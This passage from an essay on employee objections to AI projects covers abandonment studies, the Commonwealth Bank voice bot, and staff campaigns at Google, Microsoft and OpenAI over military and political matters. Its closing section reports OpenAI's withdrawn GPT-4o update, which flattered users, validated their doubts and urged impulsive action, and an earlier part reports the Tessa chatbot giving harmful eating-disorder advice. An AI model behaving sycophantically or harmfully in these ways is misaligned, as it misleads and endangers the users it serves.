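The company would stop most of its good releases even if every employee were right 98% of the time. Delays can also do harm, for instance if the release fixes a security flaw. Employees also disagree about values. Some of the students Abdalla and colleagues surveyed objected to military work, while others thought it would be an honour, and an individual veto would always let the objectors win. An executive who blocks a release has to explain the cost to the board, whereas a junior employee might not have to explain it to anyone.

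If stopping a release took three objections, the chance of blocking an acceptable one would fall to about 8%. But the tester would be powerless again if nobody else had seen the test results. Companies can also limit a veto to particular people and decisions. Amazon does something like this when it requires a second engineer to approve changes to live systems.

A weaker right might help the tester without giving every employee control over the product. Any employee could pause a release for a few days by describing a specific harm, and a named executive would have to answer in writing before the release went ahead. The executive could still release the agent, but could no longer claim that nobody had mentioned the forgeries. A pause would work less well for objections to the whole business, because the executive already knows what the company sells. An employee with that objection has to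 persuade the people who run the company, join with others to put pressure on them, or leave.

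## How often concerns stop a system, and whose concerns they are

Companies and governments do stop building or using AI systems, which researchers call abandonment, but nobody knows how often an employee's objection is the reason. Three studies have gathered cases, mostly from public records, and they are good evidence that outside critics can get a system stopped. None of the studies counts staff objections separately, so any evidence about employees is in the details of particular cases.

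### Public cases and practitioners' accounts

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for reasons of every kind, including practical ones such as a shortage of data. They drew on about 160 academic papers, news articles and reports, and sorted the reasons into six categories. The ethical concerns they list include labour displacement, and employees are among the stakeholders who might give feedback or resist. A builder's objection to job losses would therefore have fitted their scheme.

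They then looked for real cases in two places. One was the AIAAIC repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the field that describes the organisation's response, and found 143 matches. They excluded 52 of these, for instance because the organisation had only updated the system or later brought it back. The remaining 91 cases date from 2016 to 2025, and in 77 of them the system was already in use when its owner gave it up.

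The other source was a survey of 28 people who design, develop or deploy AI systems. They described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but did not.

| Reason | Public cases (of 91) | Practitioners' cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from stakeholders | 48 or 45 | 8 |
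| Legal concerns | 38 or 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development | 26 or 23 | 14 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics, such as changed priorities | 3 or 10 | 9 |

A case can have several reasons. Where there are two figures, the first comes from Chappidi and Singh's text and the second from their summary table, and they don't explain the difference. The gap is largest for organisational dynamics, which is unfortunate because a dispute between staff and managers might well fall under it. Even with ten cases, organisational dynamics would be a rare reason in the public database.

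Ethical concerns contributed to 89% of the public cases but to only three of the practitioners' cases, and in all three the team also had technical problems. For example, one team that wanted to identify high-risk labour operations worried about discrimination and privacy, but it also couldn't measure what it was trying to predict.

Chappidi and Singh count employees together with users, campaigners and everyone else who gave feedback, so we can't tell in how many of the 91 public cases an objection by employees was decisive. They describe affected users, advocacy groups and journalists as common critics. In the survey, five of the 12 abandoned systems had received feedback against building them. The feedback came from consultations with unnamed stakeholders in three cases and from users in one. In the fifth, it was resistance that a research team expected from other academics. The closest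 thing to a staff objection among the 12 came from a member of that team, who wrote that the method "our colleague was set on" wasn't scientifically rigorous.

None of the five systems that organisations pushed forward had an ethical concern listed against it either. The practitioners mostly thought that these systems wouldn't work well or that the organisation couldn't support them. One had warned a client that software for extracting details from leases might produce made-up details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". The 12 stopped systems and the five that went ahead don't show how often practitioners get their way, because the survey asked for examples of each kind and the 12 are cases where the organisation stopped, whether or not anybody had objected.

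### Why a public database favours outside pressure

Systems usually get into an incident database because they have caused a public controversy, so it is no surprise that most of the abandoned systems in the database had ethical problems and outside critics. Journalists can't report on a system that a team drops before anyone outside has heard of it.

Invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose that organisations abandon 1,000 systems in a year: 50 after a public outcry, 40 because their own staff objected in private, and 910 for reasons such as cost or poor performance. Suppose the database includes 60% of the first group, because newspapers covered them, and 1% of the rest. It would then contain 30 systems abandoned after public outcry and about ten others. Public outcry would appear to account for about three quarters of abandonments, when it actually accounts for 5%. The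 database would most likely include none of the 40 systems that staff stopped, since the expected number is $40 \times 0.01 = 0.4$.

Publicity also affects what people learn about the cases that are recorded. If a newspaper exposes a system and the owner drops it two weeks later, outsiders may give the press all the credit. Hardly anyone can see the memo an engineer sent a month earlier, or the budget forecast that had already made the managers doubtful, though either may have contributed to the decision.

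The 91 cases make up about 4% of the database, but this figure doesn't measure how often criticism stops a system. Some entries are about scams or datasets and involve no AI system that anyone could abandon. The keyword search would also have missed any cancelled system whose entry described the cancellation in other words.

The survey has different weaknesses. Practitioners know when the data are poor or the budget has run out, but they may not hear what lawyers told the executives. They may also prefer to remember a technical reason for a failed project. The survey had 28 respondents, recruited mostly through professional networks, so it can show that projects stop for quiet, unglamorous reasons, but not how common each reason is.

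### Campaigns and cancelled public systems

Two earlier studies focused on systems that people had criticised or governments had cancelled. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 systems that critics wanted their owners to abandon. Owners had abandoned 24, and the other 16 were still in use. The researchers chose cases that covered many fields and had plenty of public documentation, so these figures don't show how often such campaigns succeed in general.

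They found that campaigns tended to go through similar phases. Someone discovers the system or the harm it does, critics gather evidence and publicise it, the owner responds, and then the owner or a public authority makes a decision. Press coverage could speed this up. Oregon had spent four years piloting software that predicted child maltreatment, and decided to stop using it two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it.

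Most owners who abandoned a system did so without a court or a new law forcing them. Few explained why in public. Johnson and colleagues suspect that some had motives that don't appear in public sources, such as pressure from shareholders or disappointing financial forecasts. Objections from staff could also be missing from those sources.

Consumer products were stopped sooner than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. This suggests that outside pressure may not be a reliable restraint on automation agents. The public never sees an invoice agent that runs inside an accounts office, and suppliers may not realise they are dealing with one. Employees may be the only people who know enough about such software to object early.

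Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The most common factor, in 31 cases, was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked. Criticism or protest by civil society was a factor in 26 cases, critical media investigation in 24 and legal action in 19. Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias were a factor in 13. (A case could have several factors, and 18 of the 61 were bans or moratoriums in advance, mainly on facial recognition.)

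Reasons from inside the organisation are easier to see here, perhaps because governments publish more reviews and audits than companies do. But Redden and colleagues had no category for objections by staff. If a civil servant told a manager that the software was inaccurate and the manager cancelled it, they would have counted the case as a doubt about effectiveness. For their detailed case studies they asked to interview administrators, lawyers, politicians and campaigners, so they were less likely to hear an engineer's account.

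Concern inside government evidently wasn't always enough to stop a system. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly told thousands of welfare recipients that they owed money, and it ran for nearly four years despite scrutiny from inside and outside government.

### When an objection deserves the credit

It is easy to credit dissent, meaning an objection by employees to a decision of their own organisation, with a change that would have happened anyway. Suppose that the tester on the invoice agent warns in May that it can't spot forgeries and asks for a delay, and that the company postpones the release in June. The warning deserves the credit if five conditions hold:

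1. The objection came first. If managers had already decided in April to postpone, the tester only agreed with them.
2. The decision matches the demand. If the company had cancelled the whole product, it would probably have had some other reason.
3. Someone who took part in the decision, or a document from the time, connects it with the objection.
4. Other causes would not have been enough. If the largest customer had asked for a later date in the same week, the company might have postponed without hearing from the tester.
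5. The change lasted. If the company releases the same agent a month later under another name, the tester has achieved very little.

Timing is the easiest condition to check and the least informative. The engineer who left over the location-tracking app objected before the client cancelled the project, but nobody has connected the two events, and the client may have cancelled because it ran out of money.

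Evidence of a connection is hard to get because the company holds the documents and employs the witnesses. The condition about other causes is even harder to establish because it requires judging what would otherwise have happened. It can also be too strict. If the tester's warning and the customer's request would each have been enough alone to make the company wait, neither meets the condition, although both were good reasons. It is then fairer to say that the warning contributed.

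Abandoned systems often return, so it is worth asking whether a change lasted, though the answer bears more on how much the objection achieved than on whether it caused anything. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued to run them in Pittsburgh. PredPol, a company whose software predicted where crimes would happen, lost its contract with the Los Angeles police, renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. Many of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed also expected their organisations to return to dropped projects, for instance when there was "more time".

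The test protects against false credit, but it will miss some objections that did have an effect. For example, when the machine-learning researcher talked his managers out of the face identification project, any document from the decision would have mentioned the size of the team and not ethics.

### Whether job loss has ever been the reason

There seems to be no documented case of an organisation stopping an automation agent because the people who built it objected to the job losses. Job loss isn't among the reasons for any of the 12 abandoned systems in Chappidi and Singh's survey. For the public cases, they give separate counts for bias and privacy (41 each) but no count for job loss. Redden and colleagues don't list job loss as a factor.

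Widder, Zhen and colleagues found in their 2022 survey that builders rarely make this objection, which is part of the explanation. When someone does make it, the manager has no fault to correct.

The lack of known cases doesn't prove that no team has ever dropped an idea out of concern for clerks, since a small team could have done so without anyone outside hearing of it. But if a well-known company had cancelled a finished product for this reason, it would probably have made the news, so such cancellations are likely to be very rare, if there have been any.

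The closest case among the 40 campaigns involves Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. In May 2023 NPR reported that the charity had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and planned to replace them with Tessa. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which the chatbot gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. A vice-president of the charity accused her of lying. Two days after her post, the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down.

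The charity withdrew the chatbot, Tessa, when the public learned about the advice it gave, not when the firings became known. The job losses probably drew attention to Tessa and so may have hastened its end. The critics were an activist and other users, not the people who built it.

### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Workers whose jobs are at risk have had more success than builders. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot on its enquiries line. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, and the workers' union said it had never before been told of job cuts because of AI. The Cootamundra Herald reported 90 job cuts in total, including the 45 tied to the bot.

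Members of the Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* adds that the bank refused to be open about call numbers. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On August 21, four days before the next hearing, the bank backed down. It told Information Age, a technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles "were not redundant". It apologised to the 45 workers, who could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take the redundancy payment.

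The union's challenge meets the five conditions fairly well. It came before the reversal, and the bank did what the union had asked on the 45 jobs. The link between the challenge and the reversal is strong but incomplete. By the union's account, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue, which was close to what members had been saying. In its statement, however, the bank described an error in its own assessment and didn't credit the union.

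It is least certain whether other causes would have been enough to reverse the job cuts without the union. Information Age notes that the payments company Klarna rehired some customer service staff after replacing them with chatbots, and the Commonwealth Bank might also have had to rehire if calls had kept rising. But by then the 45 workers would probably have left, so the union can reasonably claim at least that it got them the choice to stay.

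The union had two advantages that builders usually lack. Its members answered the phones, so they could contradict the bank's figures from experience, and they could challenge the decision at a tribunal. An engineer who built the bot might have known how many calls it handled, but not how many team leaders were taking calls to make up for its shortfall. The engineer would also have been objecting to the loss of somebody else's job.

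Even here, the union won because the bank still needed the workers, not because of job loss as such. The union didn't oppose the technology. Its national secretary, Julia Angrisano, told American Banker that workers "want a tech savvy bank" but expect to take part in the change. The bank apologized over the jobs, not over the bot. If the bot had reduced the calls, the union would have needed a different argument, and voice bots are likely to get better at handling calls.

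The bank still cut other jobs after the reversal. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the bank made another 172 technology workers redundant in September 2026, bringing the year's total to more than 1,000 by the union's count. The bank said over 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles there. These figures don't show whether any of the original 45 left, and not all of the cuts were due to AI. The union blamed some of them on work moving to India, which the bank denied.

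Between September 2025 and November 2026, Australia's four largest banks cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). A parliamentary committee called their chief executives to two days of hearings, where it expected to ask about the cuts. One of the banks, NAB, had already postponed 1,500 layoffs from before Christmas until late January.

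## When employees campaign against a customer or a use

Groups of employees at Google and Microsoft have campaigned, usually to stop their employer from selling to a particular customer or for a particular use. In four of these disputes, there is enough evidence to judge whether the campaign changed the company's decision.

Most of the systems in these disputes serve armed forces or other state bodies, and some aren't automation agents. The disputes are therefore evidence of what employees can achieve together, but not of how builders regard job loss. The five-part test for judging whether dissent caused a change applies to each dispute.

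### Google and Project Maven, 2018

In September 2017 Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. As news of the contract spread internally, more than 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to take Google out of "the business of war", according to Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). They wanted him to cancel the contract and, Fortune (2018) reported, to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

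The petitioners also wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract*, 2018). Most of the engineers whom Widder and Nafus later interviewed accepted much less responsibility than the petitioners did.

The employees who signed the petition against Project Maven made up just under 5% of the roughly 85,000 people at Google's parent company, Alphabet, going by the figures in HotHardware's *Google Workers Resign Over Project Maven AI Designed For US Defense Department*. About a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, and one of those who left complained about how the company was treating employees' concerns. HotHardware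 saw no sign then that the petition or the resignations had affected Google's plans.

About two weeks later, at a meeting on June 1, 2018, the head of Google's cloud division, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Three sources described the meeting to Gizmodo, whose report appears in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. They said Greene told staff that the backlash had been "terrible for the company" and that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively.

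The campaign meets most of the test's criteria. The protest came before the decision, and the executive who announced the decision connected the two. The outcome only partly matched the protesters' demands, because Google let the existing contract run until it expired. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance but allowed other military work.

Other causes are harder to rule out. "Backlash" could include criticism from outsiders, such as the academics who wrote a letter supporting the petition. The contract was also worth only $9 million, so giving it up would cost Google little. But Google's cloud executives expected it to grow to more than $250 million and hoped it would help them win larger defence contracts. That gave them a clear commercial reason to stay, and there is no sign of a reason to leave other than the protest and the attention it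 attracted.

The principles also led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract later in 2018, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a research scientist who resigned over a later contract. Bloomberg had reported that Google was unlikely to win the contract even before the protests, because rivals had more experience with the older systems that large government agencies use, so withdrawing was a smaller sacrifice than the contract's value suggests.

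Google stayed out of Maven but returned to other defence work. The Next Web reports that it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, and that in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles after nearly seven years, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Although the petitioners changed what Google did, the Pentagon still got its software. The data company Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

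### Microsoft's headsets for the US Army, 2019

Microsoft employees tried something similar the following year, after the company won a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with a version of HoloLens, a headset that overlays computer images on what the wearer sees. In February 2019, a group calling itself Microsoft Workers 4 Good published a letter with three demands. The group wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology of any kind and say so in a public policy, and appoint an independent ethics board with the power to enforce that policy (Auganix, *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract*, 2019).

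More than 50 employees had signed the letter when it came out, and the group soon grew to over 250, according to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*. They argued that the headset, as the Army would use it, was "designed to help people kill". They also wanted "a say in how our work is used", as GeekWire quotes them. Without that say, an engineer who had improved the display for surgeons or architects could find that the improvement also helped a soldier aim.

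Microsoft refused, and within days its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told CNN that the company would not "withhold technology" from democratic institutions. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Responds to HoloLens Military Training Concerns* (2019) reports that he also said the matter wasn't about what 100 people wanted but about "being a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy". Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella responds to Army HoloLens contract backlash* reports that Microsoft remained committed to the contract.

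Microsoft had set out its position before the letter. In its official reply, it pointed to an October 2018 blog post in which it had committed to supplying the US military, and said it had heard from many employees that autumn. The money at stake and the small number of signatures also made the letter easy to refuse, so Nadella's stated principle may not have been the only reason. On the test, the objection came after Microsoft had settled its policy, and Microsoft rejected it. The company made no concession, so there is no dispute about what caused one or whether it would last.

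### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit, 2025

Microsoft did cut off part of a military customer's service six years later, but its employees can claim less of the credit than Google's could in 2018. Staff had protested against the company's involvement in Israel's war in Gaza, a much broader objection than one to a single product. The New Arab reports that a dozen Microsoft employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests.

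Journalists were investigating the same business. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft opened a review on August 15 and announced on September 25 that it had disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

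The company's president, Brad Smith, explained the decision in a message to staff (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that its own business records supported parts of the Guardian's report. Reviewers had looked at accounts, internal documents and messages, but not at the customer's stored data, because of the company's privacy commitments. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get. He acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject, but did not credit the protesters.

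Microsoft's decision came after the protests but did not closely match the protesters' demands. The company ended some services to one unit and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The evidence that the staff campaign influenced the decision is also weak, since Microsoft itself credited a newspaper. An exposé showing that a large customer was probably breaking the terms of service might well have led to the same decision without any protest.

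Employees could still have contributed without Smith mentioning it, since a company that has just dismissed protesters would not want to show that protest works. Smith also wrote that the Guardian's reports relied "in part" on sources outside Microsoft, so other sources may have been inside the company. It is reasonable to say that staff kept up the pressure while journalists supplied the evidence, but nobody has shown that the outcome depended on the staff.

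Even the partial victory may have changed little for the people under surveillance. Guardian extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* suggest that the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August report, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Rights groups wanted Microsoft to go further, and asked it in a letter to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025).

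### Google's Pentagon agreement, 2026

Alex Turner, who worked at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Google's Gemini models, gives the fullest inside account of such a campaign. In January 2026, after federal officers shot two people dead, he began trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to US immigration agencies. In February he also opposed the Pentagon's demand that AI companies let it use their models for "all lawful" purposes, objecting that this would permit autonomous weapons and the mass profiling of citizens.

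Turner doubted that another mass petition would work. He guessed that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but might care about losing ten people it could hardly replace, or even one. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

Turner first set out to show that Dean would have support. He posted about the Pentagon's demands in an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. He understood that Google disapproved of organising through large channels, so he wrote privately to the people who had reacted. Within a day or two, about 250 employees signed a petition to Dean. In March, Dean and other AI specialists signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms and was challenging the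 government's retaliation in court.

Turner also spent vacation days on a 25-page proposal for how Google could sell to governments. It would ban some uses, such as selecting targets without human control, and allow others, such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division that wanted the sales. The body could delay a deal for at most ten days. Executives could overrule it, but this would have to be disclosed in a yearly report to AI staff. On April 1 Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to two senior policy staff. They referred Turner to junior colleagues and never gave him an assessment of it.

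On April 27 more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter with a simpler demand, that Google refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not otherwise know how the military was using its models or stop a harmful use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that twenty directors and vice-presidents signed openly. Turner thought the demand was too broad but signed because he preferred it to no limit.

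Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement permits "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. It states that the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), legal experts say this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google must also help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

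News reports support the main points of Turner's story, including the size of the letter and the weak contract terms. An anonymous DeepMind researcher confirmed to Fortune that Google hadn't told staff about the agreement, and said many still didn't know about it. Turner's dealings with individual executives are harder to check. He won't describe his lunch with Dean, and his belief that Dean could have stopped the deal is a guess. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks a threat would have won at least one binding limit in the contract. But Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms he wanted, so Dean could have pushed hard and still lost.

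Google's choice had other explanations besides indifference to its staff. Other suppliers had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing them. A federal judge blocked enforcement of that label, but any company considering a refusal could see that it might have to fight the government in court. Google had also been returning to defence work for years, and the agreement continued that return.

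The objections came first, but Google did the opposite of what the objectors asked, so the campaign fails the test. It may still have had a smaller effect on the customer. In March, people familiar with the talks told the New York Times that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had given up Maven under pressure from staff. A former official said the Google signatures on the legal brief added to this worry. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 signatories from DeepMind, as well as Dean. Turner's claim to have increased the Pentagon's hesitation is plausible, but the memory of Maven alone might have caused it, and Google and the Pentagon signed an agreement within six weeks.

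On February 11, without a public campaign, Google withdrew from a more obviously military project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw internal records showing that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Turner concedes that the review evidently had some power. It could act because the project's purpose was plain, whereas a general agreement for any lawful purpose gives a reviewer no particular use to reject.

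Several employees resigned after the April agreement. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, said that management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were preparing to (Slashdot, 2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*). Google had not withdrawn from the agreement.

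Dean left in August, but the present evidence does not support calling his departure a protest. Turner, who welcomed the departure, notes that no public information connects it with the Pentagon. It became public minutes after Hassabis announced that he was stepping down as chief executive, and Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes both events as part of a wider crisis at DeepMind.

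### OpenAI staff and the president's donations

Employees have also changed an executive's political activity. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, the political group that campaigned against Alex Bores. At a tense meeting in May 2026, staff pressed the company's policy chief to clarify OpenAI's links with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1 OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which described such donations as personal. That month Brockman told colleagues that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more than the $25 million already paid, according to Yildirim (2026), *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. The headline of Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI’s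 president to back down*, credits the staff. Brockman's message supports this, although the group's unpopularity with the public also gave him reason to stop. OpenAI did not change or withdraw any product because of the dispute.

### The case for taking the contracts

The companies have given three main defences of military work. One is that the software has a limited purpose. In 2018 Google described Maven as "non-offensive" because the software would flag images for a person to review, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Some of Google's AI engineers dismissed this argument. A tool that finds vehicles in drone footage can help a commander avoid a school bus or attack a convoy, and its builders don't control how the commander uses it.

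Nadella's defence was that in a democracy, voters choose a government, which answers for how it uses its army, and a few hundred software engineers have no such mandate. This is a good argument against letting employees dictate defence policy, but a weaker one for requiring them to help carry it out. A government can buy headsets elsewhere, and an employee who refuses to make them doesn't stop anyone from voting. Relying on voters also gives the public little protection when the work is secret, because voters can't judge a use they never hear about.

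By 2026 Google was defending military use of its AI by arguing that democracies benefit when responsible companies stay involved. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, made this argument in a memo to staff quoted in TechYes' *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. A spokesperson listed uses such as logistics, translation and defending critical infrastructure, and said that providing access to commercial models on standard terms was a responsible approach. Turner answers that a company can support democratic governments and still exclude particular uses. Walker's argument justifies these terms only if Google's involvement makes military use safer than a competitor's would, which is hard to see when the contract gives Google no veto.

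Many employees held less sweeping views than those expressed in the petitions or by the executives. In 2018 Dean and others supported selling services such as Gmail to the defence industry but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons. Turner's proposal allowed missile defence. Even the line between ordinary services and AI for weapons is difficult to draw, because Google built its AI into its cloud products, including Gmail.

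Nobody knows how many employees favoured the contracts. The 81,000 or so at Alphabet who didn't sign the Maven petition must have included people who supported the contract, people who were afraid to sign and people who had never heard of the petition. Employees who are content with a contract also have little reason to organise. Some probably welcomed the work, as some of the students in Abdalla and colleagues' survey would have.

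### What gave employees leverage

Employees have leverage when ignoring them would cost the company more than giving in. The size of the contract matters a great deal. Dividing its value by the number of people who signed gives a rough comparison:

$$\text{Maven: } \frac{\$9\text{ million}}{4{,}000} = \$2{,}250 \qquad \text{Headsets: } \frac{\$479\text{ million}}{250} \approx \$1.9\text{ million}$$

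Google gave up $2,250 of revenue for each signature, far less than it costs to replace an engineer. Microsoft would have given up more than 800 times as much per signature had it agreed with its staff. Even if Maven had brought in the $250 million that Google's executives hoped for, Google's figure would have been only $62,500. This comparison leaves out profit margins and future business, and very few people who sign a petition go on to resign. Still, the difference in revenue helps explain why Google could afford to agree with its staff while Microsoft had more reason to argue.

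A campaign against job losses would be harder to win than the one against Maven. Google could drop the Maven contract and keep every other customer, but a company whose main product is an invoice agent can't drop the customers who use it to save labour, because nearly all of them bought it for that purpose.

Scarce skills help too, but they are unevenly distributed. Turner's plan relied on one person because larger groups of senior staff can break up. Executives could offer some of them large bonuses to stay, and the others, unsure who was still committed, would lose their nerve. Suppose a threat works only if all five members of a group hold firm, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. It would succeed $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time. A single person with the same resolve and enough influence would succeed 80% of the time, but nothing happens if that person doesn't want to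 act.

A much smaller group of employees can have influence when the public is paying attention. OpenAI's earlier agreement with the Pentagon provoked protests by employees, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's agreement appeared to have weaker limits but attracted less scrutiny. Customers were also punishing OpenAI, so comparing the two companies doesn't isolate the effect of employees, but it does suggest that employees do better when other people are angry about the same thing.

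### What weakened it

Organising inside Google became harder after Maven. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over the project, told Fortune that the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The heart reactions that Turner used in 2026 were a poor substitute and reached only people who happened to read the channel. Google's silence about the agreement also made organising harder, because employees who hadn't heard of the contract couldn't object to it.

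Layoffs have made the threat to resign less convincing. Laura Nolan said that technology companies want to invest in AI and think it may replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher said that automation was making it harder to mount the kind of resistance that had stopped Maven. If they are right, people who build coding agents are weakening their own bargaining position along with everyone else's. The effect is probably smaller for the few researchers companies still compete to hire.

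The dismissals at Microsoft may have discouraged other employees from protesting, though they evidently didn't end the pressure on the company. Whistleblower laws would do little to help employees who protest a lawful sale.

Rival suppliers can weaken a campaign because executives can argue that a refusal will lose the customer without preventing the harm, and the customer can prove them right by switching to a rival. By May 2026 the US government had named eight companies, including Google, in agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). But Google gave up Maven in 2018 even though a rival was available. Rivals mostly limit what a successful campaign achieves. An agreement among several companies to refuse the same uses would have more effect. Turner thought Google might have formed such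 a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown its independence earlier.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), Turner concludes that voluntary courage is too unreliable. He calls for binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that executives can't quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation.

Some of his former colleagues at DeepMind want a union. On November 12, 2026, two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support there to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The unions accused managers of treating earlier talks as a "box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides of the question.

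Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union organisers want a collective agreement that lets staff refuse to work on certain projects for ethical reasons. The union would negotiate for about 1,200 people in London, and as of the start of December, a vote was expected soon. The right to refuse would stop a project only if the company couldn't staff it with other people.

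## When staff object to releasing or training a model

Staff who test a new model have an advantage over colleagues who petition against a customer, because managers have asked for the testers' findings and expect to act on them. Those findings also affect more than one contract. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model, product teams at many other companies build agents on it, and a fault in the model can turn up in all of those agents.

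### The testers' doubts about GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually frank about how managers weighed their staff's opinions.

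Before releasing a new version of a model, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of some aspects of behaviour. Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also talked at length with the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

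The automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI's release process didn't test for it. Managers had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and they released it.

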